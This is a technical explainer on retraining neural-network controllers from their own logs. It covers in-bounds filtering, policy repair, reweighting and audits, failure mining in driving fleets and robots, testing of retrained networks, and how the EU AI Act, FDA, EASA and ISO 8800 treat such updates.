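| The machine's state shortly before the breach, replayed in a simulator with changes | Commands that worked in the simulator | An accurate simulator and computing time |

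The reason for each rejection is worth storing even if nobody trains on it. If an oven went over its limit because a thermometer was stuck at 20 °C, the oven needs a new thermometer, and retraining could teach the network to compensate for the broken one.

DAgger uses an expert's corrections. Phan and colleagues used penalties successfully on a rover and a pendulum. Training on the baseline's commands failed on the pendulum but helped in the microgrid. Policy repair is a more careful way to use those commands.

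### Policy repair

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, start with a trained network that sometimes gives unsafe commands. They assume that engineers can change the network's weights but no longer have its original training data. The baseline, which they call a safety controller, uses a model of the machine to look several steps ahead. It lets the network's command through if some sequence of later commands would keep the machine safe. Otherwise it computes a safe command and uses that instead.

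The simpler of their two algorithms, naive repair, works like this:

1. The network and the safety controller run the machine together, and a program records each state and the command that was carried out.
2. If the safety controller never intervened, the repair is finished.
3. Otherwise the program trains the network on the pairs from this round and all earlier ones, then returns to step 1.

In the first round, the substituted commands cause the change, and the network's own recorded commands act as an anchor.

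The drawback is that a safety controller aims only to avoid danger, so a network that copies it may do its job less well. Zhou and colleagues derive a limit on this loss. Suppose that a run lasts H steps, that each step costs at most 1, and that the original network was the best possible apart from safety. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes in at least one, two and three states of a run. The interventions then add at most

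ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

to the average cost. They conclude from the last term that the cost can grow with the square of H when interventions are frequent.

A simpler argument gives a much tighter limit. A run without an intervention is the same as before, and a run with one can add at most H to the cost, so the average extra cost cannot exceed ε₁H. For H = 100 and probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, this limit is 10, while the paper's formula gives 114, which is more than even the worst run could add. The concern about lost performance is still reasonable, but the formula's H² growth does not reflect how the machine behaves.

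Their other algorithm searches for a safe network that differs as little as possible from the original. It starts with the safe runs of a naively repaired network. An optimiser slightly shifts the states and commands in each run to bring the commands closer to those the original network would have given, while keeping the run safe and physically possible. The network then trains on the shifted runs. This may make it unsafe again, so naive repair follows. The two steps alternate until the difference from the original stops shrinking.

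Zhou and colleagues first tested both algorithms on a simulated car with a weak engine that has to climb out of a valley. The original network reached the top in an average of 83.8 steps, but it exceeded the speed limit they had set there. The climb took 89.3 steps after naive repair and 84.9 after minimal repair, so the minimal version avoided about four-fifths of the slowdown. It also obeyed the limit in every run without any intervention.

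The second test used a driving simulator. The network had learned from a person driving at 8 m/s, and it handled a roundabout well until the researchers added a frictionless patch, like ice. The car then slid out of its lane and stayed out, although the safety rule required it to return within five seconds.

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
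|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

Both repaired networks got back into the lane on their own. The naively repaired network had also learned much of the safety controller's slowing, and when the researchers removed the ice, it still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The minimally repaired network stayed in its lane.

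The driving test involved one roundabout and one patch of ice, in the same place during training and testing, so it doesn't show how either network would handle ice elsewhere. The safety controller also took an average of 0.39 seconds to compute its answer, although the car needed a command every 0.03 seconds. That is too slow for a real car, though a simulator can pause until the answer is ready. The network needed only 0.0003 seconds, which is one reason to transfer the safety controller's behaviour into it.

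### Correcting the commands before the breach

The command that needs correcting sometimes comes before the one that was rejected. In an example from *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023), a car with adaptive cruise control gets too close to the car ahead because it began to brake too late. The paper's program finds the unsafe stretch of a simulated run, then searches for small changes to the commands, starting before that stretch, that make the run safe. Engineers then retrain the network on the repaired runs.

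Lyu and colleagues tried this on two networks each for cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a water tank. The search usually finds several acceptable corrections, so they also compared three rules for choosing one. The share of safe runs on new test inputs rose in 12 of the 18 combinations of network and rule and fell in six. One fuel controller improved from 85.4% to 99.6%, but one cruise controller dropped from 97.4% to 76.0%. That drop occurred with the rule that picks the correction that only just satisfies the safety requirement. The same rule raised the other cruise controller from 84.1% to 96.7%.

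They suggest that the quality of the retraining may explain the failures. Every correction had made its own run safe, so a network can get worse even when its new targets are sound. An operator would need to test each repaired network before using it.

A simulator can also turn a success into a failure. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) does this by replaying successful robot demonstrations and changing the commands partway through, so that each failure begins the same way as a success. The paper used these failures to improve a model that predicts how well a sequence of commands will turn out. The model scored successes 0.124 higher than failures on average when its training data included 140 of the artificial failures, and 0.014 higher when it included 140 of the robot's own failures instead. The failures used for testing were also artificial, which favoured the first model, and the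 paper says the result doesn't show that a robot's own failures are ineffective in general.

### Reweighting the pairs that remain

An operator who has already thrown the breaches away can partly correct for this by giving some saved pairs more weight. Input x appears in the saved data in proportion to d(x)Z(x), its frequency in operation times its acceptance rate. Multiplying the loss on each saved pair by 1/Z(x) cancels the second factor:

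d(x)Z(x) × 1/Z(x) = d(x)

A pair with an acceptance rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 10, because it stands for itself and nine others that the filter discarded. In the rover example, 200 of every 10,000 steps are in tight corners and the filter saves 40 of them. Each of the 40 gets a weight of 5, so together they count as 200 steps, and tight corners again make up 2% of the data. Zadrozny's correction for the charity donors works on the same principle.

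Weighting the 40 pairs adds no information, and if four of them are false accepts, those four now count as 20. The operator also has to know Z(x), which requires at least a count of the breaches in each kind of situation. Where the acceptance rate is zero, the log has no pairs to weight.

With a deterministic controller and fixed bounds, every scan that the filter saves has an acceptance rate of 1, so reweighting scan by scan changes nothing. The rover's weight of 5 comes from treating all tight corners as interchangeable, so that 40 corners the network could handle also represent the 160 it couldn't.

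Deciding in advance what fraction of each kind of record to save, with no fraction set to zero, works better. If an operator saves every breach and a random one in ten of the accepted pairs, the 1,000-decision log shrinks to 40 breaches and 96 accepted pairs. With weights of 1 for breaches and 10 for accepted pairs, these 136 records represent all 1,000 decisions, whereas the in-bounds filter keeps 960 records and leaves out the breaches. The breaches would still need targets from one of the sources in the first table.

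### Random audits and active learning

Reweighting doesn't identify false accepts, so someone has to check some of the saved pairs. Labelling a random 5% of the 960 pairs in the example, or 48 pairs, would find on average three of the 60 wrong ones and leave the other 57 in the data.

An audit of this size gives a useful but rough measure of how well the filter works. If the reviewer finds three wrong pairs, the true number among the 960 could plausibly be from about 20 to 160. The reviewer also has about a 4% chance of finding none. Halving the width of the range would take roughly four times as many labels.

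The reviewer can also write down the right command for each pair, which gives the network some independent targets. In the oven's self-label loop, if the reviewer corrected one target in 20 instead of one in five, the command for the 180 °C dish would fall from 230 °C to only about 210 °C after ten rounds.

Active learning uses the same labelling time on inputs that are more likely to be informative, such as those on which two separately trained networks disagree. Suppose all 60 wrong commands are for one dish, which accounts for 100 of the saved pairs. If the reviewer labels 48 of those, about 29 will be wrong, nearly ten times as many as in the random audit.

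To target a sample, the operator has to know where mistakes are likely. A search based on the network's uncertainty will miss mistakes the network makes with high confidence. The error rate in a targeted sample also can't be used directly as an estimate of the overall rate. In this example, it would give 60% instead of 6.25%. It therefore makes sense to keep part of the labelling budget for random checks.

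Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, built a data store that holds the starting states from which a controller is hardest to keep safe, which is almost the reverse of an in-bounds filter. During training, a set share of each batch comes from this store and the rest from random states, so the network still trains on ordinary situations. Within the store, the chance of selection rises exponentially with a difficulty score. At one setting of the formula, a state that scores two points higher is about seven times as likely to be chosen. If the network improves on a state, a harder one can replace it.

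They also penalise the network for moving too far from a controller that already works. In tests on simulated aircraft landing and on simulated and miniature cars, they report considerably stronger safety than earlier methods. Their method includes a new safety loss, so the choice of data may account for only part of the gain. Phan and colleagues' retraining of the rover near its switching boundary is more direct evidence that the choice of data matters.

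### Driving fleets that search for failures

Companies with large car fleets search their logs for poor driving, although most of the published detail comes from the companies themselves. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic that flags suboptimal driving in the logs. Waymo says it then generates a better alternative for each event, trains the driving model on the alternatives and tests the result in a simulator. It deploys the new version only after a safety review. A separate program on each car also checks every planned path, much as a runtime monitor does.

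By Waymo's account, a flagged event enters the training data because something went wrong, and it comes with a corrected target. This combines the search for failures with something like policy repair. Waymo also says its driverless mileage now far exceeds the human driving it used to rely on for training, so the quality of the corrections matters a great deal.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that feedback from riders and communities helps find problems, and that automatic labelling programs sort the data. The company warns that without a strong Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk may remain in Waymo's own design, because the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same base model, according to the 2025 post, and could share a blind spot. Neither post reports what share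 of bad driving the Critic misses, or how much retraining on the flagged events improved the cars.

Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the first post followed several deadly incidents involving pets, and treats the post as an attempt to build trust. That is a reason to read the post as a company's case for its product, although the cycle it describes is plausible.

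Tesla has described a similar search in its presentations. Its cars can run a network in shadow mode and upload a recording when a preset trigger fires, such as the driver doing something the network would not have done. The human driver provides an independent comparison, unlike a critic built from the same model. But drivers make mistakes too, and a trigger can only find the kinds of problem its designers thought to include.

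### Robots that train on their failures

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains robots on both their successes and failures. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses camera images and a written instruction to move a pair of robot arms. After initial training, the model attempts a task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.

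A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, plus a large penalty if the attempt will fail. Comparing its predictions before and after a command shows whether the command helped. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has used ten steps to get 20 steps closer, so the commands it carried out in those steps have an advantage of +10. If the robot instead drops a cup during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −60.

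Each command in the training data gets the label "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. The robot's network takes the label as an extra input and learns to produce both kinds of command. In operation, the engineers normally set the label to "positive", so the failures can stay in the training data without becoming examples to copy.

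For making espresso and folding varied laundry, adding this experience more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

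Amin and colleagues used the same robot data to test a method that gives much less weight to commands with a low advantage, which they describe as a kind of filtered imitation. The robot had a reasonable success rate on T-shirts and shorts, but it was much slower than with their own method. The comparison is imperfect because the initial training also differed and the company was testing its own method.

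They also restart each round from the same pre-trained weights instead of continuing from the latest network, which they found useful for avoiding drift. Their method depends on people to label attempts, make corrections and reset the equipment, so an operator couldn't leave it running unattended on a machine.

In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) compared the choices more systematically on six simulated tasks. They started with networks that succeeded 30% to 65% of the time, then ran 10 to 20 rounds of 200 attempts each. Training the networks to copy every attempt, including the failures, worked worst on all six tasks. Copying only the successes helped at first, but the improvement often levelled off early.

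The best method trained a second network on both successes and failures to estimate the future reward from each command. The robot's network proposed several commands, and the system carried out the one with the highest estimate. This method gained the most from larger batches of data, and its successful runs covered a wider range of positions. The method needs a network that can propose more than one command, so it wouldn't work for a deterministic controller without changes.

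A more recent experiment found no benefit from any of these approaches. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a network to move a chess king between named squares with a simulated arm. They added 1,000 of the network's own attempts to 1,000 demonstrations, and in a larger test added 10,000 attempts to 10,000 demonstrations. Neither training the network to copy its successful attempts nor labelling every command by its advantage improved on the demonstrations alone by more than the noise in the tests.

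The labels had some effect. In the smaller test, the arm succeeded 30% of the time with the positive label, 26% with no label and 24% with the negative one. Even with the positive label, the network only matched one trained on demonstrations. Kripner and Straka also tried a setup much like Simplex, in which a scripted expert took over when failure was imminent. Training on about 1,000 of these assisted attempts did not consistently improve performance.

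The experiment covered one task with a single training run for each setting, and it did not include the human corrections or the special pre-training that Amin and colleagues used. Those differences may explain the different results. But the experiment shows that an operator can save failures, label them sensibly and still see no improvement.

### Curating demonstrations

Adding raw failures to the training data can harm a controller trained by plain imitation. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) added 8,000 failed attempts to the training data for a simulated pushing task, and the success rate of behavioural cloning fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. The success rate of a method that used the failures to learn how objects move, rather than as commands to copy, rose from 17.3% to 18.5% on average, although that gain is smaller than the variation between runs.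 *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) turns this distinction into a rule that collision data should lower the estimated value of unsafe commands and never serve as targets to imitate.

*Failing Forward* (2026) uses failures to steer a robot while it works. The researchers trained a model on 50 successful or corrected runs and 50 failures at picking up a yellow cube. The model succeeded in 50% of 50 trials, and in 92% when it also steered away from commands that it associated with failure. The gain is large, but both figures come from the same trained model, so they don't show how well a model trained only on the successful or corrected runs would have done.

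*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) describes an earlier system that selects useful segments from failed runs and adds only those to the training data. This makes sense when a robot does nine steps properly and then drops the object on the tenth.

*Learning from Failure* (2026) goes further and turns failed runs into corrections by comparing them with similar successful ones. The method works mainly for failures that came close to success. Automatic checks rejected 77% of the moments recorded after the task had become impossible to complete, but 18% passed every check and went into the training data, where they made up about 7% of all corrections. An operator who repairs breaches automatically will therefore also have false accepts among the repairs, and should include the repairs in the random audits.

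### When discarding data is right

Some records should be deleted. If mud covered the camera or a clock error paired each command with the wrong scan, the record misrepresents what happened, and no label can fix that. The operator should still base this decision on evidence about the sensor, such as a self-test, and not on whether the network breached its bounds. Otherwise, valid records of difficult situations will be deleted along with the faulty ones. If mud on the camera is common, the controller may also need some muddy images with correct targets, so that it learns to handle them.

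Privacy can be a good reason to delete a record too, but the operator can often keep something less sensitive. The corridor rover's network uses only three distances, so its log doesn't need pictures. Even a count of breaches by type of situation, without recordings, would show where the network fails and help to estimate Z(x).

There is also a theoretical case for copying only good runs. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared behavioural cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded commands and rewards without new trials. They assume that the total reward for a task lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper limits on the lost reward are

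(C − 1)H/2 + SH/N for cloning

√(CSH/N) + CSH/N for offline reinforcement learning

Here H is the effective length of the task, S is the number of states, and N is the number of recorded steps. C measures how well the data cover the best controller's behaviour. It equals 1 if the data came from the best controller, and grows if that controller often does things that are rare in the data.

With H = 100, S = 1,000 and N = 10 million, the limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for reinforcement learning if C is exactly 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no method can do much better than cloning in this case. If C is 1.01, the limit for cloning rises to 0.51, and more data of the same kind can't bring it below 0.5. The limit for reinforcement learning is still about 0.11, and more data would lower it.

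These are worst-case limits, so cloning may do much better in practice, and earlier experiments comparing it with reinforcement learning had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues also identify conditions under which reinforcement learning can outperform cloning even with expert data, for example when only a few states require one particular command. Still, the earlier example shows that the case for imitation depends heavily on near-perfect data. Operators may come close to that standard if they save only runs that an independent test has confirmed as good, but not if they rely on loose bounds.

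## Testing and approving a retrained network

Retraining can reduce a network's breaches without making it better at its task, so each new version needs testing before it controls the machine. Abeloe's 2019 patent describes an automatic test for this.

### The patent's replacement test

After retraining, the supervising controller feeds the new network a series of inputs, either random or from a stored test set, and compares each output with the bounds. If every output is within them, the new network goes into service, and the supervising controller keeps the old one as a backup or retrains it on the same data. If any output is out of bounds, the old network stays in service and the supervising controller discards the new training data. Abeloe doesn't fix the number of inputs but suggests it could depend on the size of the training sets.

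He calls the training data "verified" once a network trained on them has passed, although nobody has checked the individual pairs.

If the same bounds are used to select the training data and to test the retrained network, the test will miss the filter's false accepts. The filter saves the oven's 230 °C command, the retrained network repeats it, and the replacement test passes it. A network that set the oven to 20 °C for every dish would also pass. If a rover's only bound were a top speed, so would a network that never moved the rover.

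Stored inputs can make the test weaker still. Abeloe suggests choosing them so that the outputs "should not breach" the bounds. That is sensible if it means choosing situations where the right command is within bounds. But if engineers take the inputs from the database of in-bounds pairs, they leave out every input on which the old network breached the bounds. A deterministic network that had just commanded 300 °C could then pass without any retraining, because the database holds only inputs for which the network stayed under the limit.

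The test can also reject a large improvement, because it doesn't compare the new network with the old one. Suppose the old network breaches on 4% of its decisions, and retraining cuts this to 0.1%. With 1,000 test inputs, the new network has a 63% chance of breaching at least once. The old network would then stay in service, even though it breaches 40 times as often.

### What a clean test proves

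If a network breaches on each test input with probability p, and the tests are independent, its chance of getting through n tests without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the breach rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a network passes 1,000 tests without a breach, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its breach rate is below 0.3%. This means that a network with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so.

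That may still be far too high for a machine that makes many decisions. The last column of the table assumes a rover that takes ten steps a second.

| Tests without a breach | Upper limit on breach rate | Breaches per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 1,060 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 108 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 1 |

The tests also have to be independent. A thousand consecutive scans from this rover cover only 100 seconds of driving, and each is almost the same as the one before. If they amount to 20 separate situations, the limit is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

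The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error rate as the total probability, in operation, of the inputs it gets wrong. A test measures this rate only if inputs occur about as often in the test as in operation. Random readings for a rover's 32 distance sensors would hardly ever resemble a real place.

Suppose a retrained rover network breaches on 10% of tight-corner scans and never anywhere else. Tight corners make up 2% of its driving, so its overall breach rate is 0.2%. The choice of test inputs then largely decides whether engineers find the fault:

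| Test inputs | Chance that the faulty network passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 scans from the in-bounds log, 0.4% of them from tight corners | 66% |
| 1,000 scans in the proportions of normal driving | 14% |
| 30 scans, all from tight corners | 4% |

Thirty well-chosen scans do better than 1,000 ordinary ones. Thirty is probably too low, though, because the tight corners in an in-bounds log tend to be the easier ones.

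A machine that can keep retraining and retesting will eventually pass by luck. A network with a breach rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a 1,000-test trial. If 20 successive versions all have that rate, and each is tested on fresh inputs, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Engineers therefore need a record of the failed attempts to judge a pass.

The replacement test presents inputs one at a time, so the network's commands don't affect later inputs. The test therefore can't show small steering errors building up until the rover reaches a wall. To find those errors, engineers have to let the network drive, first in a simulator and then on the rover with a baseline controller ready to take over.

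### Checks that the bounds can't provide

An independent test set contains inputs with known right outputs that engineers keep out of training. They must choose these inputs without using the in-bounds filter. They can then count wrong outputs as well as breaches. In the earlier example, retraining cut the breaches in 1,000 decisions from 40 to 20. On an independent test set of 1,000 inputs with the same mix of situations, the retrained network would make 80 mistakes if the other 20 decisions were now right, and 100 if they had only moved inside the bounds.

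Engineers should test the old and new networks on the same inputs. If they tested each network on a separate sample of 1,000, luck alone could produce a difference of 20 mistakes. Suppose that, on the same inputs, the new network corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes and makes ten new ones. Two equally good networks would produce a split that uneven only about twice in 1,000 comparisons. The test set becomes less useful each time engineers use it to choose between networks, because they gradually select versions that happen to suit those inputs, so they need to add fresh inputs from time to time.

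Testing a retrained network on past breaches shows whether retraining fixed the fault that prompted it. For the oven, the test set would include the thermometer readings that led to the 300 °C command, and the correct command. An in-bounds filter deletes these readings, so an operator has to store them separately. The operator also has to keep some of the breaches out of training, since a network may learn the right answer for one recorded breach and still fail in a similar situation. If an operator holds back 20 of 40 past breaches and the new network handles all 20 correctly, its failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 14%. Because the test set contains only hard cases, the result is weak evidence of how the network performs in ordinary operation.

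Shadow mode lets engineers compare the old and new networks on live inputs. They can find where the networks' commands differ without labeling any data, and an expert can then review only those cases. If the networks disagree on 2% of steps, the expert can skip the other 98%, but will miss any mistakes the networks share. Because the old network is still driving, the comparison also leaves out places that only the new one would reach.

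Abeloe's design already has most of what is needed to test a retrained network, because two networks run on the same inputs while only one controls the machine. He lists a growing difference between their outputs as a possible sign of a security breach. After one network is retrained, the same comparison would show what the retraining changed.

Rollback restores an earlier set of weights. It limits how long a bad version stays in control, but a person or an automated check first has to detect the problem. In Abeloe's scheme, a breach or another trigger starts the rollback, so a network that burns dinners at 230 °C without setting off a trigger would stay in service.

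The number of stored versions matters as well. Abeloe gives three as an example. If an oven retrains every week and its owner notices a fault after five weeks, all three stored versions may have it. The factory weights, which his database can also store, are a safer fallback. The operator must also remove the bad pairs from the training data, or the next retraining may bring the fault back.

### Which machines the EU AI Act covers, and when

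The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that control machines. As of October 2026, its main high-risk requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on the kind of machine:

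| Machine | How the requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that serves as a safety component in electricity supply | Directly, under the Act's list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Insulin pump | Directly, because it is a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | Through new requirements under the EU's machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Car or aircraft | Through rules for vehicles or aviation | No single date |

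The European Parliament and Council recently removed machinery, including the factory robot, from the products to which the Act's technical requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law. It may also limit some of the Act's requirements for other products, such as medical devices, if the law for those products protects people at least as well.

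Only some controllers are high-risk under the Act. For product safety, it covers an AI component if its purpose is to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people or property. A component used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A neural network that acts as a runtime monitor would clearly qualify in a product that needs outside safety approval. It is less clear whether the controller it monitors would qualify. The maker might argue that a verified baseline makes the controller's failures harmless, but that depends on how reliable the baseline and the switching rule are.

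Machines on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council don't specify whether new weights count as a change of design. If new weights do count, a machine that retrains every week could lose its exemption.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). This exemption does not cover a machine that retrains itself in a customer's kitchen, because that machine is already on the market.

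### Feedback loops, training data and planned changes in the Act

Article 15(4) comes closest to addressing self-selected data. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in service must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will affect "input for future operations". They must also address any such feedback loops that remain. The same paragraph allows makers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, and a baseline controller would fit that description.

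How much this covers depends on how courts and authorities read "input for future operations". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as cases in which a model's outputs change the distribution of its data, which is the performative loop. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system whose bias against some applicants grows when it is retrained on its own outputs. The second reading would cover a controller trained on its own saved commands.

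Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act does not mention the selection of training data. A broad reading could cover an in-bounds filter, because the network's output determines whether the input enters the training data. On a narrower reading, a log with too few tight corners is not a "biased output", and the article would not cover the filter. It is also unclear whether a network that engineers retrain at a central site "continues to learn" in the sense of the Act.

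Article 10, on data, deals with selection more directly, requiring training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Makers must document where the data came from, look for gaps, and examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where outputs influence later inputs. An in-bounds log would be unlikely to meet these requirements on its own if the machine is meant to work in situations where it used to breach its bounds. But the article doesn't forbid self-labels or in-bounds filters, so a maker could use them along with other data that fill the gaps.

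An insulin pump's log is health data, which EU privacy law protects more strictly than most personal data. The European Parliament and Council moved the AI Act's permission to use such data into a new Article 4a. A maker may use health data to find and correct biases if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough, but must delete the health data once it has corrected the bias. The permission covers only this purpose, so a maker would need another legal basis to retrain a pump on patients' records to improve its performance.

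Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the maker set them out for the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council left this rule unchanged.

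Although a maker can't know in advance which weights retraining will produce, it can specify which data the machine may save, how often it retrains, how far performance may change and which tests a new network must pass. A plan with only the patent's replacement test wouldn't limit how many wrong commands the network could give, as long as those commands stayed within bounds.

Other articles of the Act make breaches harder to overlook entirely. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system after sale. A maker could filter breaches out of its training data and still keep them in this log. A recital of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes monitoring after sale as key to dealing with the risks of systems that keep learning. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this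 monitoring.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers plan changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer includes the plan in its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such plans in 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) recommends what to put in them, but its recommendations are not binding.

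A plan for updating a network describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The method should cover collecting and labeling new data, retraining the network, evaluating the result and releasing the update. The manufacturer should set the pass marks beforehand and keep any version that fails out of service. The plan can cover both automatic updates and those engineers make by hand.

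A manufacturer that used an in-bounds filter would therefore have to explain it as part of its data collection. The FDA could ask what happens to the rejected doses and whether the remaining data still represent the patients who will use the pump. The guidance has no separate rule for data that a device selected by checking its own outputs, but it does call for evidence that the changed device is still safe and effective. A count of breaches couldn't supply that evidence, because a pump could keep every dose within its limits and still leave a patient's blood glucose too high. Testing is also harder because, as in the clinical simulations described earlier, a model's predictions can alter the records that engineers use to test its successor.

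### Aircraft and road vehicles

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has so far left learning in flight out of its machine-learning guidance. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers networks that learn before approval and keep the same weights afterwards. It would not cover an aircraft that retrained its own controller in service.

Manufacturers can still use flight records to train a later version on the ground. EASA expects them to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. Meeting these expectations would reveal many of the gaps left by an in-bounds filter, but EASA does not treat selection by the system itself as a special case. EASA's concept paper is not law. Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the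 Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components.

For road vehicles, the closest match is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which the International Organization for Standardization can issue before it agrees on a full standard. Carmakers follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. Under it, engineers have to define, check and maintain safety requirements for data sets, and safety work includes monitoring vehicles after sale. It doesn't mention in-bounds filtering by name, but a carmaker that retrained on in-bounds records would have to account for the missing situations under these general requirements.

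Five of the ten practitioners whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed said that the safety standards their companies used were not suitable for developing neural networks and similar models. One pointed out that ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, didn't cover whether training data were representative. Another said that the standard gave acceptable failure rates for hardware but none for software.

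Because of these gaps, companies often based their safety case on a conventional monitor. One interviewee objected that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor" when it should depend on both. If an operator combined the in-bounds filter with the patent's replacement test, safety would depend on the monitor even more, because its bounds would also determine which data the network was retrained on and whether it returned to service.
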